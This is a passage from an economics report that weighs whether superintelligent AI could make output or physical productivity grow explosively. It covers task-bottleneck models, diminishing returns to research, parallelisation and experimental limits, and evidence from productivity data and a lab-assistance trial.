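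The 87% is weaker evidence for bottlenecks than it looks, because Jones and Tonetti assume a low σ rather than estimating it from this history. The loss is 57% with σ = 0.1 and 134% with σ = 0.5, and in the second case TFP would have fallen. The loss grows with σ because, at a higher σ, automation accounts for more of the rise in workers' productivity, so it takes faster machines to explain the rest of TFP growth. Any of these values can fit the same history. The exercise does show that if tasks are complements, past growth came mostly from automating new tasks, and perfecting machines at old ones would not have been enough. By the same logic, an intelligence explosion that stopped at cognitive tasks would resemble the freeze.

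### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti then make automation depend on research. A fixed share of output pays for research, which adds to a stock of ideas. Ideas make machines much more productive and people slightly more productive, so firms automate more tasks. This raises output, which pays for more research, in a loop the paper calls a flywheel. The low σ and steeply diminishing returns to research work against this loop. In this report's notation for the idea production function, λ is 1 and β is 3, so each time technology doubles, sustaining the same growth rate takes eight times as much research.

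Both simulations start in 2020. In the first, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth.

In the other simulation, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. If people must always do 3% of tasks, income stays finite and growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve in the model. In the slower simulation, whether machines eventually take over every task makes almost no visible difference for 75 years.

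The strength of the loop determines whether growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti derive an approximate measure of it from the data:

Strength ≈ [growth of h + automation rate/(1−σ)] / growth of total output

Growth explodes if the value is above 1. With total output growing at 3% a year, of which 1% comes from population, the private business figures give (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or just under 1, so the historical economy is very close to the threshold. A σ of 0.5, with everything else unchanged, would raise the private business value to 1.3. Using the computer industry's automation rate of about 4% instead gives a little over 2.

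A strength above 1 doesn't necessarily bring a fast explosion. As in the self-improvement equation, the time until the blow-up is 1 divided by the product of the initial growth rate and the amount by which the strength exceeds 1. For the computer industry, this gives 1/(1.06 × 0.042), or about 23 years, though in the full simulation it takes closer to 40. For a strength of 1.3 and initial growth of 2%, the formula gives about 170 years.

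The estimates have changed between versions, but the overall result has not. In January, Jones and Tonetti estimated the gain in output after forty years at 19%; their March estimate was 13%. Slides from a talk Jones gave in May 2026 include newer runs, in which growth in the fast case reaches 13% a year.

Neither simulation represents an intelligence explosion. The slow one extrapolates from a period in which machines could do only some cognitive tasks. The fast one assumes that cranes, ovens and harvesters will improve as quickly as computers have, which comes close to assuming the explosion in physical productivity that is in question. It still shows that the remaining bottlenecks can delay a growth explosion by decades, even when machines improve that quickly.

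### Objections to the slow scenario

Critics object mainly to the assumed pace of automation. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general physical work about as well as a typical person to arrive around 2030, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to learn skills that carry over from one task to another. The data behind the simulations end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect the change. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will keep doing some tasks for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires.

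The objection to old data is fair, since a trend estimated before a breakthrough cannot show the breakthrough's effects. The forecast about robots has less support. It relies partly on the rapid increase in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, but those tasks are cognitive, and the argument assumes that the trend extends to physical work. Jones offers driverless cars as a counterexample, because they are still spreading more than twenty years after DARPA, the US defence research agency, held its 2005 race for them. But much of that delay came from software, which superhuman AI might write quickly. If it did, the remaining obstacles would be designing the hardware and building enough of it. Bayesian Investor also expects bottlenecks after 2030, but more in inputs such as energy than in human labour.

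Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that the model's single stock of ideas raises productivity at every task in fixed proportions. In a real economy, inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. Complementarity strengthens this incentive, because the scarcest tasks take a growing share of spending. This omission is serious and suggests that simulated growth is too slow. But a large reward does not guarantee an invention. Nursing, for example, has been expensive for decades, and no machine can yet do most of it.

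The model also has no room for AI that improves itself, because its single stock of ideas doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas. Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers would grow with investment in AI. In the model, capital can already replace people completely at any task it can do, so digital workers would amount to very productive machines for cognitive tasks. They would remove bottlenecks such as negotiating a business deal, which Jones and Tonetti also list among the tasks that may need people for decades, but they would not remove bottlenecks such as rewiring a building. Coey also notes that people and machines often do a task together. An electrician with expert AI guidance might rewire a building faster even if no robot could do it, and a model in which either a person or a machine does each task leaves out that gain.

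Coey also doubts that parameters from the past will hold. AI may make discoveries easier by finding and combining earlier work, and this would lower β. These are suggestions for a better model, and Coey concedes that proposing extensions is far easier than building them. The simulations probably understate the effect of an intelligence explosion, but we can't say by how much without such a model.

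Elasticities of substitution may also be higher over decades than over years. If wages rise, a factory can soon run its existing machines for longer hours. In ten years, its owners can build a different factory, and in thirty, engineers can design machines for jobs that used to be manual. The small fall in computing's share of income fits this pattern. But part of the higher long-run elasticity comes from invention, so an economy with cheap cognitive labor and no new physical technology would not necessarily have that part.

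A further objection is that growth may come from valuable goods that need little material. A computer chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s but doesn't need anything like 50 million times as much silicon. At the rate in the table, TFP in computers and electronics rose about 47-fold in thirty years. Medicines are another example. Conversable Economist highlights Jones's point that AI could speed up research on cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's, and a pill that adds years of life may weigh less than a gram.

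This weakens any claim that a fixed supply of materials must soon stop growth in the value of physical goods, but it does not show that abundant thinking would increase the number of houses or tons of steel produced. The chip industry's gains also came from new physical equipment and processes, so they are better evidence that thinking can raise output through invention than that it can do so through direct use in production.

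### US productivity in late 2026

AI has become very good at some kinds of cognitive work. Jones notes that Claude Opus 4.5 did better than any human on Anthropic's two-hour coding exam. If cheap cognitive work could raise output quickly on its own, we might see the first signs in labour productivity, which is output per hour worked.

Labour productivity in US businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, as output rose by 3.7% and hours by 0.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). But single quarters are noisy, and growth over the whole year was 2.1%, according to the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports growth of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. Manufacturing productivity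 grew at an annual rate of 0.3% in the latest quarter, rising 2.2% for durable goods and falling 1.7% for nondurable goods.

Productivity has grown somewhat faster than before, with no sign of an explosion. We can't credit AI with the whole improvement, because the comparison starts in 2019, before chatbots came into wide use. Labour productivity also rises when firms buy more equipment or low-productivity businesses close. In the same release, labour's share of output was 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Continuing automation would lower labour's share, but so would a rise in profits for other reasons.

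These figures are a weak test of bottlenecks. Thinking is not yet almost free, and firms need time to reorganise around it. Jones estimates that electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy. More importantly, optimists and sceptics expect similar numbers at this stage. A low σ implies modest gains from automating part of cognitive work, and so does a theory in which growth takes off only after machines have removed the last bottlenecks. The measurements are also uncertain. Statisticians have just revised second-quarter growth from 1.4% to 2.1%, a change as large as the difference between the periods before and after 2019. The data do count against the fast simulation as a description of the present, because it has income per person growing by about 5% a year in 2026, more than twice the recent growth rate of labour productivity.

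## Could superintelligence make physical work itself explosively more productive?

In the second channel, AI invents better machines, materials and methods, so the same workers and equipment get more physical work done. This would raise the ceiling that limits the first channel when σ is below 1. If every worker and machine became ten times as productive at physical tasks, the ceiling would be ten times as high. If physical productivity exploded, output could explode too, no matter how poor a substitute thinking is for physical work.

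### The equation for physical invention

Aghion and colleagues describe this channel with a single equation. With A for cognitive productivity, as before, and B for productivity at physical tasks, it is

dB/dt = A^γ · F(K, L)

The left-hand side is the speed at which physical productivity improves. F(K, L) is the contribution of capital and labour, and γ is the spillover exponent, which measures how strongly cognitive productivity speeds up physical invention. A tenfold rise in A makes invention ten times as fast if γ is 1, and about three times as fast if γ is 0.5.

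Aghion and colleagues conclude that an output singularity follows directly from superintelligence whenever γ is above zero. A becomes infinite at date t*, so any positive power of A does too, and physical productivity is then improving infinitely fast.

But a quantity can reach an infinite speed while its level is still finite. Finding the level takes a further calculation, which is not in their chapter. Hold capital and labour fixed, so that F(K, L) is a constant c, and divide the equation by the self-improvement equation, dA/dt = A^(1+φ):

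dB/dA = c · A^(γ−φ−1)

Integrating from the starting values A₀ and B₀ gives

B = B₀ + c · [A^(γ−φ) − A₀^(γ−φ)] / (γ − φ)

If γ is larger than φ, B grows without limit as A does. If the two are equal, the formula becomes B₀ + c · log(A/A₀), which also has no limit but rises very slowly. If γ is smaller than φ, the term A^(γ−φ) shrinks to zero, so B is still finite when A becomes infinite.

The table uses the earlier example, with φ = 0.5 and cognitive productivity initially growing by 100% a year. Physical productivity initially grows by 1% a year.

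| Years | Cognitive productivity | B if γ = 0.25 | B if γ = 0.5 | B if γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.8 | 100 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 1.98 | 10,000 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| 1.998 | 1 million | 1.04 | 1.14 | 21 |
| 2 | infinite | 1.04 | infinite | infinite |

With γ = 0.25, physical productivity has risen by only 4% by the time intelligence becomes infinite. Most of the rise in intelligence happens in the last few days, which leaves too little time for inventions to accumulate. This weakens Aghion and colleagues' argument less than it may seem, because if intelligence merely stayed enormous after t*, invention would continue at enormous speed and the physical explosion would come a little later.

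Their condition may also be easy to meet. In Ord's derivation, φ equals λ − β, where λ is the exponent for research effort in AI and β is the exponent for diminishing returns. If physical research also depends on the amount of machine thinking devoted to it, γ is the λ of physical research. If λ is the same in both fields, γ exceeds φ whenever AI research has any diminishing returns. In the example, where λ is 1 for AI research, γ would be below φ only if λ for physical research were below 0.5.

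That argument covers more thinking, but not better thinking. The benefit of adding a smarter researcher, rather than another of the same ability, probably varies by field. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models these "marginal returns to intelligence" and proposes linking AI benchmarks to the opportunities in each field. Until someone does this for physical technologies, any value of γ is a guess.

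### Diminishing returns in physical research

The equation for B has no B on the right-hand side, so a fixed research effort adds the same absolute amount to physical productivity each year. This already implies some diminishing returns, corresponding to β = 1 in the idea production function, where each doubling of productivity doubles the effort needed to maintain the growth rate. The historical record suggests that returns to research have diminished faster than this.

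The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. For the whole US economy, it uses TFP growth as the growth rate and estimates the number of researchers by dividing investment in research and other intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers. In the 2017 working paper version, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while TFP growth had slowed somewhat, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

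The same pattern appears in individual technologies. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In cancer research, each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Research productivity fell at more than 85% of sampled firms listed on US stock markets.

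Bloom and colleagues get β by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which the technology improves. For chips this is 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. For the US economy it is about 5% divided by 1.5%, with a published estimate of 3.1 (3.4 in the working paper). Each doubling of productivity multiplies the research needed for the same growth rate by 8.6 at β = 3.1, but by only 1.15 at β = 0.2. Chip research looks so unproductive today mainly because chips have improved so much.

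Most estimates of β for crop yields lie between 2.5 and 7.2. So β varies widely even among physical technologies, and we don't know whether its value for robots, mining equipment and building methods would be closer to that for chips or for crops. The economy-wide figure of 3.1 is a reasonable middle case, but it averages over offices and hospitals as well as factories.

Some economists dispute that ideas have become scarce. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* draws on a 2025 paper by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who count patents instead of inferring ideas from growth. The average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by about 50% since 1977, although the data are too noisy to be sure it rose at all. Firms also get three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar, meaning patents whose text differs from earlier ones and resembles later ones. But the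 stock-market value of the average patent has fallen, which the article attributes to innovative firms finding it harder to take market share from less productive ones.

Patents are an awkward unit here, because a firm can file as many per dollar as ever while each one raises productivity by a smaller percentage. Weak competition also can't easily explain the chip figures, since density is a property of the chip itself. The OECD reports that broader measures of US farm technology show a slowdown too, one that climate and pests do not easily explain. Still, the economy-wide β probably reflects both the difficulty of discovery and slow adoption. Cheap machine researchers would help with discovery, but farmers who distrust a new seed would not necessarily buy it any sooner.

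Very fast invention could weaken the incentive to adopt new technology. Aghion and colleagues build a model in which every innovation requires one step that machines can do and one that needs human researchers. As machines speed up their step, each invention displaces the last one sooner, the private return to the human step falls towards zero, and innovation tapers off. Superintelligent AI could presumably do the human step too, but investors in a new kind of factory would still want it to earn back its cost before a better one appears.

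### Infinite intelligence and a finite ceiling

To see what diminishing returns do to a physical explosion, set physical productivity to 1 today and let R be research effort as a multiple of today's. If g is today's growth rate, the idea production function with λ = 1 becomes

dB/dt = g · R · B^(1−β)

Collecting the terms in B and integrating gives

B^β = 1 + β · g · (cumulative research effort)

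where cumulative effort is R added up over time, so that one year at a thousand times today's effort counts as a thousand years.

If cumulative effort becomes infinite, B does too, whether β is 0.2 or 7.2, even with diminishing returns. Whether cumulative effort becomes infinite by t* again depends on whether γ is at least as large as φ.

If research effort is finite, β matters a great deal. Suppose that AI raises research effort to some high level and then stops improving, and that physical productivity would grow by 1% a year at today's level of effort. The table shows how long physical productivity would take to rise tenfold.

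| β | Today's effort | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (chips) | 290 years | 3.5 months | 2.6 hours |
| 1 | 900 years | 11 months | 8 hours |
| 3.1 (US economy) | 41,000 years | 41 years | 2 weeks |
| 7.2 (corn, higher estimate) | 220 million years | 220,000 years | 220 years |

At the economy-wide β, a thousandfold increase in research effort would raise productivity tenfold in about 41 years. Growth would average roughly 6% a year, which is much faster than anything in US history but hardly an explosion. A millionfold increase in effort would produce the same tenfold rise in about two weeks.

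Growth would slow sharply over time, which the averages don't show. With a thousand times today's effort, physical productivity doubles in the first three months. Each later doubling takes 8.6 times as long as the one before, so the second takes two years and the third takes 18. In the intelligence explosion, by contrast, each doubling came sooner than the last. With a million times today's effort, the first tenfold rise takes two weeks, but the next still takes 51 years.

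### Can a million times as many researchers work at once?

These times assume that extra research effort is fully parallel, so that a million researchers achieve in a day what one achieves in a million days. This is unrealistic, because it implies that at β = 3.1 and a million times today's effort, physical productivity would double in the first two hours, before anyone could cast a new part.

A λ below 1 is the usual way to allow for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, a millionfold increase in effort has the effect of only a thousandfold increase. But historical growth roughly fixes the ratio of λ to β, so halving λ means halving β too, to 1.55. With both changes, the tenfold rise takes 70 years at a thousand times today's effort and a little over two years at a million times. The less research can be done in parallel, the more slowly very large increases in effort produce results, even though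 the lower β means discoveries are less scarce than they seemed.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks that even this is too generous, because with any fixed λ above zero, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell's counterexample is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

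He therefore proposes that useful research effort equals either the effort available or the amount that current tools allow people or machines to divide up, coordinate and recombine, whichever is smaller. An accurate simulator of the production line, for example, would let many teams test changes at the same time. If such tools set a finite limit at every date, infinite intelligence does not imply infinitely fast invention, at least where intelligence means more researchers. The speed of physical invention would depend on how quickly the tools improved.

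This is a gap in the equation for B, and nobody has measured how much it matters. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since each new copy can start with everything the others know and needs no training. Trammell expects easier coordination to cause a large one-time jump, and he still thinks automated research will probably bring a technological explosion. He also points out that AI could advance research by getting smarter, which does not depend on dividing up the work. In their review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek leave open whether automating research alone would make growth explode or only raise it to a higher, bounded rate.

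The need for physical experiments would limit parallel work further, and it affects smarter researchers as well as more numerous ones.

### Better fishermen, same pond

Aghion and colleagues use the term "search limits" for the objection that easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking. They write that AI might be a far better fisherman, but "it would not change what is in the pond".

Part of the historical decline in research productivity may have had more to do with how much researchers had to learn than with ideas getting harder to find. AI might escape this growing burden of learning. As evidence for the burden, Bloom and colleagues cite work by Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors were filing their first patents at later ages and that research teams had grown. If the burden accounted for half of the measured β and AI escaped it, β for AI would be 1.55. A thousand times today's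 effort would then raise physical productivity tenfold in about two years instead of 41.

We can't tell from the historical data whether the true share is a half, a tenth or nine tenths, because all the researchers were human. This uncertainty matters as much as any other in the calculation. The low β in chips, one of the most knowledge-intensive industries, is weak evidence that the burden of learning need not dominate. But chips may just be a field with unusually many ideas left to find.

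New fields can also replenish the supply of easy-to-find ideas. In cancer research, lives saved per publication rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, then fell. Bloom and colleagues take this to suggest that ideas may get easier to find at first in some areas. Aghion and colleagues speculate that AI could make ideas easier to find in general by combining existing ones in new ways. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas, and people can examine only a tiny fraction of those combinations.

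However, the economy-wide estimate already includes the gains from new fields. Semiconductors, antibiotics and gene editing all arrived during the period when research productivity fell 41-fold. To reverse the trend, AI would have to open up many more new fields per unit of research effort than people did. A mind far better than ours could possibly do this, but there is no direct historical evidence for it. Aghion and colleagues also note that natural laws may put an upper limit on physical productivity, which further research could not raise.

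### Where self-improvement might level off

Since a thousandfold and a millionfold increase in research effort lead to such different results, much depends on where the intelligence explosion stops. Ord lists several possible ceilings. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself, since even an ideal reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world and could not predict every chaotic system. Much lower ceilings might come from the available energy and matter, from silicon chips, or from neural networks, if neural networks are far from the best way to turn computation into thought. The first self-improving system might also have a flaw that stalls its successors before they get near any of these ceilings.

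Training data may be the ceiling that matters most for physical work. Ord notes that existing data lack much of the information that people can't put into words. Much manual skill is of this kind, such as knowing by feel when a bolt is about to strip. Much recent progress in AI has also come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Self-improvement could therefore make AI far better at mathematics and programming while its grasp of machinery lagged behind, which would mean a low γ in the equation for B.

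An infinite value of A might not mean unlimited intelligence. If A were the average time between an AI's mistakes, it would become infinite once the system stopped making mistakes at its usual tasks, even though its abilities were still finite. Ord warns that popular measures of AI progress, such as the length of the tasks a system can complete, have the same property. Physical invention would not become infinitely fast just because such a measure became infinite. A constant γ only makes sense if A measures something that continues to help inventors however large it gets.

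Ord finds it plausible that AI research will speed up as machines take it over, then settle into very fast exponential growth, and finally level off.

To see how physical productivity would respond to such a path, suppose that machine research effort grows tenfold every year for six years and then stays at a million times its initial level. Let γ be 1, β be 3.1 and initial productivity growth be 1%, and assume again that effort is fully parallel.

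| Year | Research effort | Physical productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 1 million | 21 |
| 7 | 1 million | 32 |
| 16 | 1 million | 60 |
| 106 | 1 million | 124 |

For the first two years, little changes outside the computer industry. By the sixth year, physical productivity is more than doubling annually. Growth then falls to 47% in the seventh year and to about 3% a year by year 16, although the machine researchers are as capable as ever. Once intelligence has reached its ceiling, physical productivity would keep growing fast only if research effort kept growing, and the extra effort could come only from building more computers. At β = 3.1, doubling research effort every year would double physical productivity about every three years.

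## Would experiments and equipment hold back automated research?

The calculations so far treat research as thinking alone. Research on physical tasks also requires laboratories, prototypes, materials and waiting time, and more thinking does not directly supply any of them. An engineer with a better design for a drill bit, for example, still has to make the bit, fit it to a rig and run it until it breaks.

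### Adding laboratories to the formula

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, bring physical inputs into the idea production function by splitting research effort in two:

R = C^0.7 · P^0.3

Here C is cognitive research effort, and P is the physical labour and equipment used in research. The exponent 0.7 is the cognitive share, which they base on US data showing that about 70% of research spending goes to labour. Some of that labour is manual, but they argue that AI could also replace some of the other spending.

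If P is fixed, R grows only 0.7 times as fast as cognitive effort, C. To produce the same technological progress, cognitive effort must then grow about 43% faster (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43) than if research needed only thought.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's benchmark is a century of technological progress in a decade. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, a model without physical inputs requires research effort to jump about 21-fold at the start and then grow by 40% a year, for a total increase of roughly 620-fold over the decade. If the model includes physical inputs (P) but holds them fixed, research effort has to jump about 80-fold and then grow by 57% a year, for a total increase of about 7,400-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a 10,000-fold increase. Even in their conservative projection, AI research effort grows ten-millionfold in the decade after it matches human research effort, so they expect limits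 on physical inputs to slow progress but not to prevent a century's worth in a decade.

If cognitive research effort rises in proportion to cognitive productivity, the formula also implies a spillover exponent γ of 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.53. That is just above the φ of 0.5 in the worked example, so physical productivity would still explode.

However, the formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between thinking and physical inputs, and the argument depends mainly on this assumption. It implies that research needs some physical inputs, but that a single laboratory could support any rate of invention if enough minds worked on its results. If the two inputs are instead strict complements, each experiment needs a fixed amount of thought and any more is wasted. R then equals the smaller of C and P, and a century of progress in a decade requires physical inputs to jump 21-fold and then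 grow by 40% a year.

The table shows research effort as a multiple of today's when P is fixed and cognitive work starts with 70% of costs.

| Cognitive effort | Strict complements | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 3.3 | 20 | 126 |
| 10 million times | 1 | 3.3 | 36 | 79,000 |
| unlimited | 1 | 3.3 | 37 | infinite |

At σ = 0.5, even unlimited thinking would raise research effort only 3.3-fold. With the economy-wide β of 3.1, physical productivity would then take about 12,000 years to rise tenfold, compared with 41 years at a thousand times today's effort. Any σ below 1 also undermines Aghion and colleagues' route to a singularity, because γ then falls towards zero as thinking becomes abundant, instead of staying constant.

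### When AI does only some of the research

The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, of the growth models) divides research into many tasks. People can do all of them, and machines, including microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do some. A laboratory with a fixed budget uses whichever is cheaper for each task and divides its money among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

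Suppose that tasks accounting for a share s of the budget become free and unlimited. Progress then speeds up by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5, the value in Jones's main examples, this is 1/(1−s)². The exponent is the same as in Korinek and Suh's formula for workers who change tasks, because here the laboratory moves the money it saves to the remaining tasks.

About a third of research spending goes to things other than labour. If all the tasks machines now do in research became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. But AI can't do the work of a particle accelerator or a building. If AI made only half of the machine tasks infinitely productive, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

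Much larger gains are possible once AI takes over researchers' own tasks. With infinitely productive machines, progress would be 4 times as fast if they took over a quarter of the human tasks and 225 times as fast if they took over 90%. But both figures depend on laboratory equipment becoming infinitely productive too, and Jones warns that they would be harder to reach without that. If AI did every human task for free while equipment, materials and buildings stayed as they are, progress would be 9 times as fast according to the formula.

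With MacAskill and Moorhouse's labour share of 70%, the factor would be 11, compared with 3.3 in the table for the same σ. It is higher because Jones's laboratory spends the money it saves on salaries on more equipment. One laboratory can easily do this, but all laboratories can do it at once only if manufacturers can supply enough equipment.

Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast, which is roughly what the Industrial Revolution did for economic growth. At σ = 0.5, AI has to take over about half of the human research tasks before a tenfold speed-up is possible. If AI takes over 60% of the tasks, research machines must also become about 100 times as productive as they are now. If it takes over 80%, they must become about 10 times as productive. These figures are for the initial speed-up, before diminishing returns reduce it.

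### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The σ of 0.5 comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who estimated σ for each of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It was below 1 in every field, with a median of about 0.5. But they estimated it from differences among researchers, so it is only a loose guide to whether better thinking can make up for a shortage of equipment.

Jones also points to tools that far outperform people. In his 2026 talk *AI in Research & Development*, he notes that statistical software can run in seconds a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand. Economics does not seem to have sped up tenfold as a result, though he concedes that this is hard to measure. Telescopes and microscopes are similar cases. Like the history of computing, these examples don't show what would happen if AI did all the thinking.

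He also argues that a rocket can't fly without an engine, however good its other parts are, but this makes the engine essential only in the weak sense.

Both sides cite AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one. Jones replies that finding a protein's shape is only one step in designing a drug, and that many of the other steps are experimental. Both can be right, since Jones is talking about designing drugs and not just predicting shapes. AlphaFold was also trained on structures that laboratories had spent decades determining, so even its speedup depended on many earlier experiments.

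### Waiting for results

Jones's bottlenecks limit how much research a budget buys. Experiments also take time, which money can't always shorten. Dario Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, asks what would limit a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of AI systems that each outperform Nobel laureates and work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. Amodei, a former biologist, runs the AI company Anthropic. He lists five limits:

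- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
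- Physical laws cannot be broken.

He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing cell tests that replace animal tests. In biology, he guesses that AI could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one because he thinks experiments and hardware need some minimum number of rounds. A project that needs five successive rounds of three months each takes at least 15 months, however many laboratories work on it. This delays the first results, but it doesn't limit how many projects can finish at the same time. Amodei is therefore open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one.

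His case for a large speed-up rests on the history of biology. He thinks that a small number of major discoveries, about one a year, drive more than half of the field's progress. Many of these are new measuring or editing techniques. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. For example, biologists had known of the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes. This is a reasonable argument that more insight would help, but it relies on hindsight. We know which overlooked ideas turned out to be valuable, but not how many equally promising ones would have used up laboratory time and failed.

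Amodei has kept to the forecast, though he said in July 2026 that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year (IBTimes UK, *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*). He blamed the limits of current systems, researchers' ability to use them and the infrastructure around research. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

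### From proofs to drug trials

Mathematics and software need few physical inputs, and computers can check many of the results. An AI system can write a program, test it and try again many times in an hour. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that by early 2025 the best systems could solve more than 70% of the real software problems in a standard test. Whole research projects were harder. In a 2025 benchmark that Jones cites, the best AI system completed 21% of the 8,316 tasks involved in replicating 20 machine-learning papers. AI has improved a great deal since then. Jones agrees that superintelligence could multiply the rate of progress enormously in fields like these. But a theorem or a program raises productivity at physical tasks only once somebody applies it to a machine or a process.

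In materials science, design is already far ahead of laboratory work. GNoME, another Google DeepMind system, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as people had known before, but someone still has to make each promising candidate and test whether it is useful. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) find in *AI in Science* that AI helps more in biology, which has plenty of data, than in physics, where surprising observations are rare. They also find that it helps more at the design stage of research than in finding questions to ask.

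Some delays in laboratories come from cognitive work, though. Fortune (2026) reports that the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, two large American research organisations, are using AI agents to analyse and label data and to coordinate work, which can make a project take years. The report is based on interviews announcing the partnerships, so it is evidence of where these laboratories see bottlenecks, but not of how much time AI saves.

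The best experimental evidence on AI and manual laboratory work is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

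The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the AI group 5.2% did, against 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. A larger share of AI users succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%, which could also be chance), and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further through the procedures at 21 of 22 steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

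So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, so they overestimated both how many participants would succeed and how much AI would help. The participants were novices, who may not notice a wrong answer, and they did the tasks separately, with materials already in the laboratory.

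The trial therefore gives little information about expert scientists working with today's AI, let alone with superintelligence. Part of the difficulty was that the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or reagents, which better models could correct. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches skills that text does not. Those skills would remain a bottleneck as long as AI could only advise inexperienced people.

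Drug trials have the longest waits, averaging nearly 7.5 years according to OpenAI, and the cost of developing a drug doubles roughly every nine years. Amodei attributes much of the delay to weak drugs, because detecting a small benefit takes a large study. Better drugs would need smaller trials, and regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. In a later interview, he speculated that trials might eventually take one year. Teslo objects in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier to progress. A better drug also wouldn't shorten a trial that has to measure whether patients live longer.

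But drug trials are a poor guide to how fast physical work could improve, because testing times probably vary as much across physical technologies as β does. Engineers can test a new robot gripper in an afternoon, while a crop variety needs a growing season and a protective coating for bridges may need years of exposure to weather.

### Getting more from each experiment

One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's replies to the laboratory objection is that the slowest fields do not set the average pace, so fast progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for slow progress in medicine. That may be true of technology in general, but it only weakly supports an explosion in physical output, which depends on the fields where people have to build and test things.

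Simulation is a better reply, because it turns a physical task into a cognitive one. In Jones's model with σ = 0.5, halving the share of the budget that still needs a laboratory quadruples the speed-up from unlimited thinking. Cutting that share from a third to a sixth, for example, would raise the speed-up from 9-fold to 36-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulation to replace many experiments in materials science, biochemistry and robotics. But researchers can trust a simulator only where they have compared it with reality, so new kinds of materials and machines would still need physical tests.

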